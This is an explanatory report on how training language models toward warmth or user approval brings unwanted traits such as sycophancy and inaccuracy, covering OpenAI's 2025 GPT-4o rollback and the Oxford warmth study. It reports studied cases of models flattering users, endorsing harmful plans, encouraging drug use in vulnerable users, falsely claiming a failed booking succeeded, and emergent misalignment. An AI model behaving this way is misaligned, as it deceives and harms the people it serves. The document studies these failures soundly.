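# When training a language model toward a wanted trait also brings unwanted ones

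## What it means for one trained trait to bring another

Developers may train a language model to be warm, truthful, cautious or playful, and training toward one of these traits often changes others that nobody chose to change. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models on chatbot answers that had been reworded under instructions to sound kinder but keep the same content. They then asked the models questions in which the user also stated a false belief, for instance asking for the capital of France and adding that it is probably London. The kinder models answered these questions wrongly 11 percentage points more often than the originals.

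A trait is a stable tendency in how a model responds, such as warmth, caution or flattery. Researchers measure it over many prompts because a single reply can't establish a tendency. A linked trait is one that changes, without developers intending it, when they train a different trait. In the example, the trained trait is warmth, the degree to which a model's wording leads users to infer friendliness and good intent. The linked trait is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user when accuracy or the user's interest calls for something else. Ibrahim and colleagues count any output that affirms a user's stated belief, whether or not the belief is correct. This lets them measure sycophancy without claiming that the model has a motive, as the everyday word implies.

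Linked traits are common. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, targeted 24 traits one at a time in three models, by prompting and by training, and scored the results on all the others. Across 237 successful runs, the other traits moved on average about a quarter as far as the targeted one. Some of that movement is expected, because a few pairs of traits, such as power-seeking and self-preservation, overlap in meaning, and the example answers never showed one trait alone.

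### How training gives a model its traits

Training begins with pretraining. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the model better predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which does little except continue text. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the base model Llama 3.1 405B was given the text "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced the right name, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gave the name and the dates in office and stopped. A base model has already learned the habits of many kinds of writer, and which habits go together, before developers start to train its character.

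Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. One of its main methods is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect example responses and train the model to imitate them token by token. SFT has no way to mark which features of an example matter. If a developer supplies five hundred warm replies and many of them also leave a mistake uncorrected, the model learns both to be warm and to leave mistakes uncorrected.

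Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a language model using scores for whole responses. The model produces several responses, a scorer rates them, and an update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. With human feedback, people compare responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which ones they would prefer. Those predictions serve as the scores. Lambert calls such a reward at best a proxy for the real objective and warns that training can optimize the proxy too far.

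Each source of scores is a reward signal, and developers usually weight several and add them:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

The weights given to different scores can change which reply training rewards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reply correcting the user's mistake scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for user approval, while a reply endorsing the mistake scores 0.2 and 0.9. With weights of 0.7 on accuracy and 0.3 on approval, the correction wins by 0.75 to 0.41. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the endorsement wins by 0.62 to 0.60, so training rewards sycophancy even though no developer asked for it.

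Character training is post-training meant to shape a model's personality and values as well as its skills, and it can use either method.

### Four routes to an unwanted trait

An unwanted trait can arrive with a wanted one in at least four ways. The remedies differ, so it matters which is at work.

If two traits occur together in the human writing used for pretraining, a model that learns to produce one becomes more likely to produce the other. People who want to spare someone's feelings soften hard truths and tell white lies, so Ibrahim and colleagues expected warm wording and accommodating behaviour to occur together in training text. On this account, fine-tuning a model on warm replies makes it write more like people who write warmly, and they seldom contradict anyone. Marks, Lindsey and Olah, writing for the AI company Anthropic, have proposed a more general version called the persona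 selection model, in which pretraining gives the model a distribution over characters and post-training narrows it.

Hunter and colleagues tested something close to this. They matched their traits to constructs from personality psychology, had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, supply the known correlations between those constructs in people, and used these correlations to forecast the effects of fine-tuning. The forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.32 with the outcomes, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering and 0 no relation. Some forecasts were far off. For example, training on cooperative answers raised compliance with harmful requests and lowered agreeableness, the reverse of what human psychology predicts. Still, correlations between traits in people are only a stand-in for what occurs together in text, so the modest figure is weaker evidence against the text route than it might seem.

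The representation route concerns the finished model's internals. While a model runs, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A trait direction is a direction in the space of these numbers along which a given trait grows stronger or weaker. If the directions for two traits overlap, training that pushes along one also pushes along the other, whatever caused the overlap. The overlap may well come from text. *PERSONA* (2026), a study of personality directions, reports that the directions for "nervous" and "careless" point partly the same way, and suggests this is likely because anxiety and lapses of attention appear together in writing. One case can therefore involve both routes, with the text route explaining where the link came from and the representation route explaining where it is in the model.

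If raters or a reward model score two traits well, reinforcement learning raises both, even if the traits weren't already linked inside the model. *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, a critique of training on human feedback, describes sycophancy as one possible result of taking helpfulness to the extreme, because a reply that assumes the user is right looks more helpful. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that raters may similarly reward warmth over correctness without meaning to.

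The data route covers two kinds of accident. The fine-tuning examples may carry the unwanted trait, as when a rewrite meant to change only the tone also drops a correction. Or fine-tuning may degrade the model for reasons unrelated to the trait, such as distribution shift, a mismatch between the fine-tuning data and the tasks on which researchers test the model. Hunter and colleagues looked for this second kind by training on datasets designed not to elicit any particular trait. In Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, this neutral training shifted traits about half as much as the typical spillover from targeted training. The model refused fewer harmful requests and showed less care for the user. In the targeted runs, too, it drifted toward its base model, and Hunter and colleagues suggest that almost any fine-tuning may undo some of the earlier post-training.

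### Telling the routes apart

Each route predicts something that the others do not, or do not predict as readily.

| Route | Observation that supports it | Observation that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The linked trait follows associations in human writing, in many models, even when a prompt alone induces the wanted trait | The linked trait moves against those associations |
| Representation | Suppressing the linked trait's direction holds that trait steady while the wanted trait still changes | Removing the overlap makes no difference to the linked trait |
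| Reward | Among equally warm (or cautious, or playful) responses, those with the linked trait score higher, and changing the reward changes the trait | The linked trait appears after training that used no scores |
| Data | Neutral or opposite-style training on the same conversations moves the linked trait too, or readers find the trait in the examples | Such controls leave the linked trait where it was |

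Telling whether warmth or the training data caused a loss of accuracy depends mostly on the controls, and a badly chosen control can mislead. Ibrahim and colleagues retrained some of their models on the same conversations in a cold style and saw little or no loss of accuracy, which is evidence against the data as the cause. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) describes a control that kept the tone of the original answers, and there performance fell at least as much as after warm training. A cold style may improve accuracy by being direct, and that gain could hide damage from the fine-tuning itself. Keeping the original tone avoids this problem, but it doesn't show what effect warmth has when the dataset itself does no harm.

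Prompting is a useful check because it doesn't change the model's weights. If telling a model to be warm is enough to produce more errors, fine-tuning damage cannot be the whole explanation. Ibrahim and colleagues did find more errors with prompting, though the effect was weaker and less consistent than with fine-tuning. But prompting can't rule out earlier rewards as the cause, because the models researchers prompt have usually been through reinforcement learning, which may have already tied the two traits together. Supervised fine-tuning of a finished assistant has the same limitation. To rule out earlier rewards, a researcher has to start from a base model.

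The text and representation routes are the hardest pair to separate. Suppressing a direction in the model's representations can show that the link between two traits depends on that direction, but it can't show whether the link came from human writing or from a later stage of training.

### The geometry of linked traits

The representation route has a simple mathematical form. Let v_A and v_B be the directions for a wanted trait A and another trait B, each scaled to length 1. A common way to find such a direction, which *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applies to a list of 240 traits, is to take the average activations over responses that show the trait and subtract the average over responses that suppress it. If training moves the activations a distance a along v_A, the projection on v_B changes by

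a (v_A · v_B) = a cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two directions.

Suppose training moves the activations 10 units along the direction for trait A, so a = 10. If the cosine between the directions for A and B is 0.4, an angle of about 66 degrees, the activations also move 4 units toward B. If the cosine is 0, the directions are at right angles, and moving any distance along A leaves the projection on B unchanged. If the cosine is −0.4, the activations move 4 units away from B, which is desirable if B is an unwanted trait such as sycophancy.

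The same arithmetic gives the amount of intended movement lost when a link is removed. Subtracting the overlap with B from v_A leaves v_A − 0.4v_B. Ten units of that combination change the projection on B by 10 × (0.4 − 0.4) = 0 and the projection on A by 10 × (1 − 0.16) = 8.4. The intended movement falls by 16%, and in general by a share equal to the square of the cosine. The loss can be larger in practice. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports that steering (adding or subtracting a trait direction while the model runs, without changing its weights) became much less effective when the directions for the Big Five personality traits were forced to be fully independent. The method adopted in the study separates only pairs with cosines above 0.5.

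The measured overlap between traits varies from study to study. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* found that the directions for the Big Five personality traits were correlated, while *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found nearly orthogonal axes for the same traits. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), the directions for honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness and corrigibility (openness to correction) tend to have positive cosines with one another and negative cosines with those for sycophancy, power-seeking and confidence. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, report that the alignment between warmth and compliance with harmful requests depended on the fine-tuning data, though they call this evidence suggestive.

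Real training also never moves activations only along one trait direction. The full change is a·v_A plus a remainder, and the remainder can also project onto B's direction. The cosine between the A and B directions does not account for that projection.

Behaviour also does not change linearly with activations. Moving activations four units along the sycophancy direction does not produce a fixed number of flattering replies, because later layers transform the signal nonlinearly. A model may keep correcting its users until the shift passes some threshold. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* also raises the possibility that a trait occupies a small subspace rather than a single direction.

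In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) show most clearly how much these complications matter. They steered three open models toward about fifty behaviours each and scored 67 behaviours every time. The cosine between two directions explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several refined measures 23%. A cosine is the same from A to B as from B to A, but the effects often were not. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering toward thoroughness increased the disclosure of uncertainty, but steering toward the disclosure of uncertainty reduced thoroughness. Training could differ from steering, but these results are reason enough to treat a cosine as only a hint of side effects.

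The cosine between two directions does not show whether one trait causes the other. The directions can overlap because the responses researchers computed them from share some incidental feature, such as length. Testing for causation requires an intervention.

### Emergent misalignment

The traits discussed so far are ones a developer might want, but in emergent misalignment the trained behaviour is itself bad. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security holes. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on selected questions unrelated to code, asserting for instance that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The rate rose to about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1,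 and other groups obtained rates of up to 40% by training models on bad medical, financial or sporting advice. Secure code did not have this effect, and neither did the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, say for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the intent implied by the answers matters more than their content. That fits the text route, since someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program is probably malicious in other ways. Later work also supports the representation route, having found an internal "toxic persona" feature that such training strengthens and that then becomes active on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues still regard the cause as open. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* proposes that the behaviour spreads because the general solution is more stable and efficient, although a model can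 learn the narrow task alone. Experts in a pre-registered survey had failed to predict emergent misalignment.

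## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: user approval and sycophancy

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The company wanted the model's default personality to feel more intuitive and effective across many tasks, but the update also made the model noticeably more sycophantic, so OpenAI withdrew it within days.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation), which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday 28 April they began to restore the previous version, and that took about 24 hours. OpenAI published a brief explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a much longer one, *Expanding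 on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

In the April post OpenAI called the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous". In the May post it added that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged people toward impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Neither post quotes a conversation, but researchers have documented similar behaviour in other chatbots and in earlier OpenAI models. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) gives the example of a user who asked whether it was wrong to have lied to a girlfriend for two years about being unemployed. The model excused the lie without complimenting the user, answering that the actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire to understand" the relationship beyond money.

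*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gives a simpler example. GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest producer of rice in 2020. When the user objected without giving a reason, the model apologised and changed its answer to India.

### What OpenAI thinks went wrong

OpenAI trains its updates with supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning. The reward signals cover whether a response is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The company tests many small adjustments separately, then combines them into one model and evaluates the result.

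The April update combined several such adjustments that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains from a user's earlier conversations) and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably increased sycophancy further because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

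A heavy weight on approval can make the worse reply win, as in the earlier example of a user's mistake. Several lightly weighted signals can do the same together, even if each is harmless alone. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a user plans to resign tomorrow without any savings and asks for an opinion. Reply A points out the risk, and reply B calls the plan brave. On the primary signal, which counts in full, A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.5. One team adds an approval signal with a weight of 0.3, on which A scores 0.3 and B scores 0.9. Another team adds a signal for conversational ease with a weight of 0.4, on which A scores 0.4 and B scores 0.8.

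| Signals in the total | Reply A (warns) | Reply B (praises) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary only | 0.80 | 0.50 | A |
| Primary and approval | 0.89 | 0.77 | A |
| Primary and ease | 0.96 | 0.82 | A |
| All three | 1.05 | 1.09 | B |

When each team tests its own change, the careful reply scores higher. Only the combined model learns to praise the plan, even though nobody lowered the score or the weight that the primary signal gives to caution. Actual training is more complicated, since updates shift the probabilities of many responses at once, and OpenAI has not described the memory and data changes as reward signals. But the arithmetic shows how changes could pass separate tests and fail when combined.

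It is less certain whether this is what happened. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and published neither the weights nor an ablation, in which it would retrain the model with one change left out at a time and measure sycophancy in each version. The rollback can't replace an ablation because it removed every change at once. The two posts also differ on how new the thumbs data was. In April OpenAI presented it as a normal part of teaching models to apply the company's principles, while in May it described an additional signal introduced with this update. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on the May post, Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the data this way for the first time after collecting it for years. Perhaps earlier models had learned from it less directly, but OpenAI doesn't explain this in either post.

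Another possible explanation is that supportiveness and agreement were already linked inside the model, so training for a more supportive personality could have raised sycophancy even with the old reward weights. OpenAI wrote in its April post that desirable qualities, such as trying to be supportive, can have unintended side effects. The public evidence favours the reward explanation mainly because OpenAI, which can see the training runs, blames the rewards, and because independent research gives good reason to expect that training on user approval would increase sycophancy.

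### Why approval favours agreement

People who ask a chatbot for advice usually can't check the answer when they rate it. They can judge whether the reply was pleasant and sounded sensible, and a reply that agrees with them tends to seem both. By the time any bad advice causes problems, the rating is already in the training data. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, add that users often don't see everything the chatbot did, and that a few may reward harmful replies on purpose.

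The evidence that raters favour agreement is older than the update. Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of replies from a public Anthropic dataset in which crowd-workers had picked the more helpful of two. They had GPT-4 compare the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. Then they fitted a logistic regression to predict the crowd-workers' choices:

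p(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Here φᵢ is +1 if reply A shows more of feature i, −1 if reply B does, and 0 if there is no difference. The weight αᵢ measures how much raters favoured that feature. The function σ turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in data held back from the fit. A 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data predicted about 72%, which suggests that the 23 features captured much of what the raters were responding to.

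Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which reply a rater chose, though not always the best. Raters were also more likely to choose truthful replies. No single feature changed the probability of a reply being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, so raters preferred agreement only slightly. Even a slight preference may be enough to make a model sycophantic, because reinforcement learning rewards agreement repeatedly.

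The preference model Anthropic used to train Claude 2, an assistant released in 2023, had a similar weakness. Sharma and colleagues gave it 266 misconceptions, each stated by a user, and had it score a persuasive reply that agreed with the user against replies that corrected the mistake. The agreeing reply outscored a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually lost to a correction that also explained the mistake, but still won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. These figures are close to the worst case, because each agreeing reply was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. Human raters also tended to choose the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Those raters didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, whereas a ChatGPT user who clicks thumbs-up may well believe what the reply endorses.

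Optimizing for such scores does not always raise sycophancy, however. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to tailor its feedback to what users liked and to repeat their mistakes. But when Sharma and colleagues used the same preference model to select the best of up to 32 replies from another model, the selected replies repeated users' mistakes less often and agreed less with their stated beliefs. Claude 2 was also already sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so Sharma and colleagues concluded that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contribute too.

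In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 checkpoints, or saved versions, from five families of open models, covering stages from the base model through supervised fine-tuning and preference training to release. Base models seldom dropped an answer because the user objected, but every post-trained checkpoint showed this behaviour. When the objection named an alternative answer, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. This form of sycophancy therefore comes mainly from post-training, but not necessarily from approval scores, since post-training includes supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't use them. Approval could still affect supervised fine-tuning through its examples, because some of those used at OpenAI come from existing models that may have learned from ratings.

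### What happens when approval is the only reward

Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot on simulated user approval alone. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already been through safety training. Another language model played the users and rated the conversations. The researchers trained the chatbot on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, let it talk to users again, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped improving.

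Harmful behaviour emerged in all four settings tested, within a few rounds of training. In therapy-style conversations, the model learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted encouragement. When users asked political questions, it learned to agree with even the most extreme views. In a booking task, the booking tool returned an error that users couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the failure, so it learned to claim that it had made the booking. In the fourth setting, users wondered whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks.

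In these runs every user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users open to such influence. The model learned to recognise these users from cues about their character and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful after training on user feedback.

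The obvious weakness of these experiments is that no real person took part. Williams and colleagues concede this, and they call the feedback in the smoking example unrealistic. They respond that their argument holds if even a small minority of real users reward replies that harm them. That seems a safe assumption, but we can't infer from it how strong the effect would be at OpenAI, where approval was one signal among several and the training method was different. The experiments show what happens when a model is trained on approval and nothing opposes it. Approval had much less influence in the April update, and the effects were milder.

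### Do real users prefer sycophantic replies?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied real people in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). They first measured how often 11 chatbots endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. The prompts were 3,027 general requests for advice, 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

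The chatbots affirmed users 49% more often than people did. The 49% appears to be a difference in percentage points. On the general requests, the models' average rate was 48 points above the human rate of 39%. On the Reddit posts, it was 51 points above a human rate of zero, from which a relative increase can't be calculated. The human rate was zero because Cheng and colleagues chose posts on which people had condemned the writer. The models endorsed 47% of the harmful acts, for which there was no human comparison.

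These rates exclude replies that took no explicit side, so only 885 of a typical model's replies to the general requests counted. But Dana Calacci, a Pennsylvania State University researcher who was not involved, told Scientific American that sycophancy tends to get worse in longer conversations, so short tests may understate it (*AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*).

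Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit users had judged them to be wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a chatbot instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified.

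People who received the endorsements became more convinced that they had been right, by 25% in the live chat and by 43% and 62% in the imagined conflicts. They also became less willing to apologise or make amends, by 10% in the live chat and by 21% and 28% in the imagined conflicts. Yet they rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, and in the live chat they were 13% more likely to say they would use the model again. According to Stanford, participants judged the sycophantic and non-sycophantic models equally objective, which suggests that many could not tell when a model was simply siding with them.

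One of the experiments also varied the tone of the replies, making some warm and informal and others neutral and machine-like. Tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or whether they wanted to make amends. In this experiment, the endorsement distorted people's judgment regardless of how friendly the wording was. The experiment measured how replies affect readers, so it doesn't show whether making a model warmer also makes it endorse more.

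These experiments compared a sycophantic model with one that disapproved. They didn't include a neutral model because, Cheng and colleagues explain, people often took neutral replies as approval. So the experiments show that people prefer endorsement to criticism, but they don't measure how people would choose between endorsement and a sympathetic reply that also raised the other person's point of view. If users liked that kind of reply nearly as much, a developer would lose little approval by training for it.

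The preprint of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 11 models, including a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, five months before the failed update. All 11 affirmed users more often than people did, so OpenAI's April changes must have strengthened a tendency that GPT-4o already had. Restoring an earlier version could undo the increase but would not remove the tendency.

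### Why the review did not catch it

Before releasing an update, OpenAI tests the model on fixed sets of prompts ("offline evaluations"), has experienced staff talk to it at length, and runs safety checks. It then runs an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new model while others keep the old one.

The April update did well on the offline evaluations and in the A/B test, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used for deployment decisions tracked sycophancy. The safety checks that could block a launch focused on direct harm by malicious users, so a model that encouraged an ordinary person's bad decision could pass them. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but had not yet made that research part of the release process.

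More fundamentally, the A/B test was a poor safeguard because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had also been used in training, along with preferences between replies and patterns of use. A model that has learned to earn approval will do well on a test that measures approval, whether or not its advice is good. The preferences that Cheng and colleagues found would also favor sycophancy in such a test, since their participants rated the sycophantic model higher and were more willing to use it again.

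Human testers came closest to finding the problem. Some reported that the model "felt" slightly off and others were more concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against favourable metrics and launched the update, which it later admitted was the wrong call. Willison considers that decision the company's biggest mistake in the affair.

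A standard sycophancy benchmark might not have helped detect the problem. Williams and colleagues tested the models they had trained on simulated approval with benchmarks from Sharma and colleagues, and the scores often barely changed, even when every simulated user had rewarded harmful replies. When only 2% of users in the therapy setting had done so, the scores no longer differed from the original model's. These benchmarks test how a model handles factual claims or comments on a piece of writing, but not whether it endorses a person's behaviour. Agreeing with what a user says can even conflict with endorsing what they did. As Cheng and colleagues point out, if a user says "I think I did something wrong" and a chatbot answers that they did what was right for them, it has disagreed with their statement but still told them what they hoped to hear.

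In its May post OpenAI announced several changes to its process:

- Problems with personality, reliability, hallucination or deception can block a launch, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good.
- Evaluations for sycophancy become part of the deployment process.
- Hands-on testing counts for more in the final decision.
- Some updates will go first to volunteers, in an opt-in "alpha" phase.
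- The company will announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

These measures should make it easier to catch a sycophantic model before release, but they don't stop training from producing one. In its April post, OpenAI had gone further and promised to change how it collects and uses feedback, giving much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This would address the problem of users rating advice before they know its consequences, but OpenAI didn't explain how it would measure long-term satisfaction. It also promised a choice of default personalities, since one default can't suit 500 million people.

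### GPT-5: less sycophancy, then more warmth

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, published on 7 August 2025, the company trained its next major model directly against sycophancy. It scored replies for sycophancy in conversations that resembled real ChatGPT use, and used the score as a reward signal. It considered the earlier change to the system prompt a weaker tool, because system prompts influence a model's output less than post-training does.

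On an offline test of sycophancy, where lower is better, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145. The fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, a reduction of 64%, and the version that reasons at length before answering scored 0.040. OpenAI also randomly sampled replies to real users in early A/B tests. The fast version of GPT-5 was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o with free users and 75% less often with paying users. OpenAI called these A/B figures preliminary.

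The GPT-5 result is better evidence for the reward route than anything OpenAI published about the April update, because OpenAI deliberately changed the reward and the trait shifted as expected. It still isn't a controlled comparison, because GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways and OpenAI didn't report how GPT-5 would have scored without the extra signal.

*GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the system card, warns that training against recognisable sycophancy may in the long run teach models a subtler kind that users don't notice, though it accepts that in the short run this would still be a large improvement on what GPT-4o did. The experiments by Williams and colleagues give this worry some support. When they used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot in the booking task stopped lying about bookings and instead began to talk users out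 of travelling. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training was even less effective. Even when such data made up 75% of the total, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved the models' benchmark scores.

GPT-5 should also be tested with a measure of sycophancy that OpenAI hadn't trained against. The preprint by Cheng and colleagues lists GPT-5 among the 11 models they tested, and Stanford reports that all of the models affirmed users more often than humans did. This is consistent with OpenAI's figures, which compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o rather than with people. GPT-5 improved greatly on GPT-4o but was still more affirming than a human adviser.

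Many users disliked GPT-5 for other reasons. They complained on Reddit and other platforms that its answers were shorter and less engaging (TechCentral.ie, *OpenAI tweaks GPT-5 to make it ‘warmer and less annoying’*, 2025). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised a warmer personality. OpenAI announced the change on 15 August, eight days after the system card, in a post reproduced by Dataconomy (*GPT-5 is now friendlier than before*, 2025). It said users would notice small touches such as "Good question" or "Great start", which it distinguished from flattery, and that internal tests had shown "no rise in sycophancy" compared with GPT-5's previous personality.

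The post contained no figures, so outsiders can't tell how small an increase the tests would have detected. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* observes that OpenAI also didn't explain how praising what a user writes differs from sycophancy. The difference presumably depends on whether the praise is deserved. Saying "Good question" before an accurate answer does little harm, but a model that opens every answer this way will also praise bad questions and poor starts. OpenAI's claim could well be true, since the company described the changes as subtle and had recently trained the model against sycophancy. But Ibrahim and colleagues found that much stronger warmth training did raise sycophancy, so the claim needs figures to support it.

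The 69% drop in sycophancy is also an average across all users, so we can infer little from it about people who are easily led if most of the remaining sycophancy falls on them. Altman had written on 10 August, in a message quoted by Futurism, that most users can keep reality and fiction apart but "a small percentage cannot". The 2% experiment by Williams and colleagues concerned such a minority.

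OpenAI moved some way toward measuring this in October 2025. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compared the default ChatGPT model of 15 August with an update of 3 October, and introduced tests for emotional reliance on the chatbot. The company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on recognising distress and directing people toward real-world support, and it reported 65 to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its desired behaviour. These figures cover distress and dependence rather than sycophancy, so they can't show whether the warmer personality had made the model more agreeable.

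## Training models to be warm: the Oxford experiment

Ibrahim and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute ran a controlled experiment to test what warmth training does on its own. They took five finished assistants and trained them further to sound warmer, then compared each with its original version on the same questions. In *Nature* on 29 April 2026, they reported that the warm versions gave wrong answers 7.43 percentage points more often on average, and that the gap widened when users said they were sad or stated a false belief. The GPT-4o and GPT-5 cases don't isolate the effect of warmth training, because OpenAI changed several parts of GPT-4o's training at once in April 2025 and published no figures for the warmer GPT-5.

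### Making the models warmer

The training data came from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations that users donated. Ibrahim and colleagues filtered out unsafe content, sorted the rest by type of request (such as factual, creative, technical or advice) and drew equally from each type. This gave them 1,617 conversations containing 3,667 chatbot responses. They kept conversations in which ChatGPT had refused a request, because a dataset without refusals might have taught the models to stop refusing.

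GPT-4o then rewrote every response. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), the preprint of the same study, includes the instructions given to GPT-4o. The model had to write like the user's closest and most supportive friend by expressing empathy, validating feelings, offering reassurance and saying "we". It also had to keep every fact and technical detail unchanged and add little length.

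The researchers fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations: Llama-8b and Llama-70b (two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1), Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o. They trained the four open models with LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-4o. Training ran for up to ten epochs, or complete passes through the data.

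The Oxford researchers tracked warmth with an automatic measure called SocioT Warmth. It uses GPT-2, a small older model, to calculate how much more likely a text is after words such as "My friend said" than after words such as "The stranger said". Scores rose steeply for two epochs of fine-tuning and then levelled off, so the researchers mainly compared each original model with its version at epoch 2. Human raters also judged the fine-tuned models' outputs to be warmer.

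### The questions

Ibrahim and colleagues chose four sets of questions with checkable answers: TriviaQA on general knowledge, TruthfulQA on common misconceptions, MedQA on medicine, and MASK Disinformation (Disinfo) on conspiracy theories. They took 500 questions from each set except Disinfo, which has only 125. MedQA consists of exam questions, so they reworded these to sound like a user asking about a brother or a wife.

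The researchers then added different kinds of context to the user's question. Some versions included a statement of happiness, sadness or anger, such as "Nothing seems to be going right". Others expressed closeness to the chatbot, deference to it or authority over it, or made the stakes high or low. Including the unmodified question, there were nine contexts, and each appeared with and without a false belief. The final analysis covered 439,792 answers.

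GPT-4o graded the answers leniently, according to the preprint. An answer passed if any part of it matched the correct one, and failed only if it endorsed a listed wrong answer or contradicted the right one. Two of the researchers also graded 235 of the answers. One agreed with GPT-4o on 90% of them and the other on 86%.

Refusals counted as neither correct nor incorrect, except on Disinfo, where they counted as correct. This affects the two Llama models most. The original Llama-8b declined about 5% of the medical questions and the warm version 0.4%, and Llama-70b changed almost as much. If the original models declined the harder questions, the warm models answered a harder set, which would slightly exaggerate the loss of accuracy. The drop in refusals could also mean that warmth training made these models less cautious about medical advice. But the researchers detected refusals by searching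 for phrases such as "I cannot" and "as an AI", so the warm models may have worded their refusals differently.

### The average loss of accuracy

The error rate rose on all four sets of questions: by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The simple average of these is 6.8. The headline figure of 7.43 comes from a logistic regression, which estimates the effect of warmth while allowing for the fact that some questions are harder and some models weaker:

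ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + 0.4266 × warm + (task) + (model)

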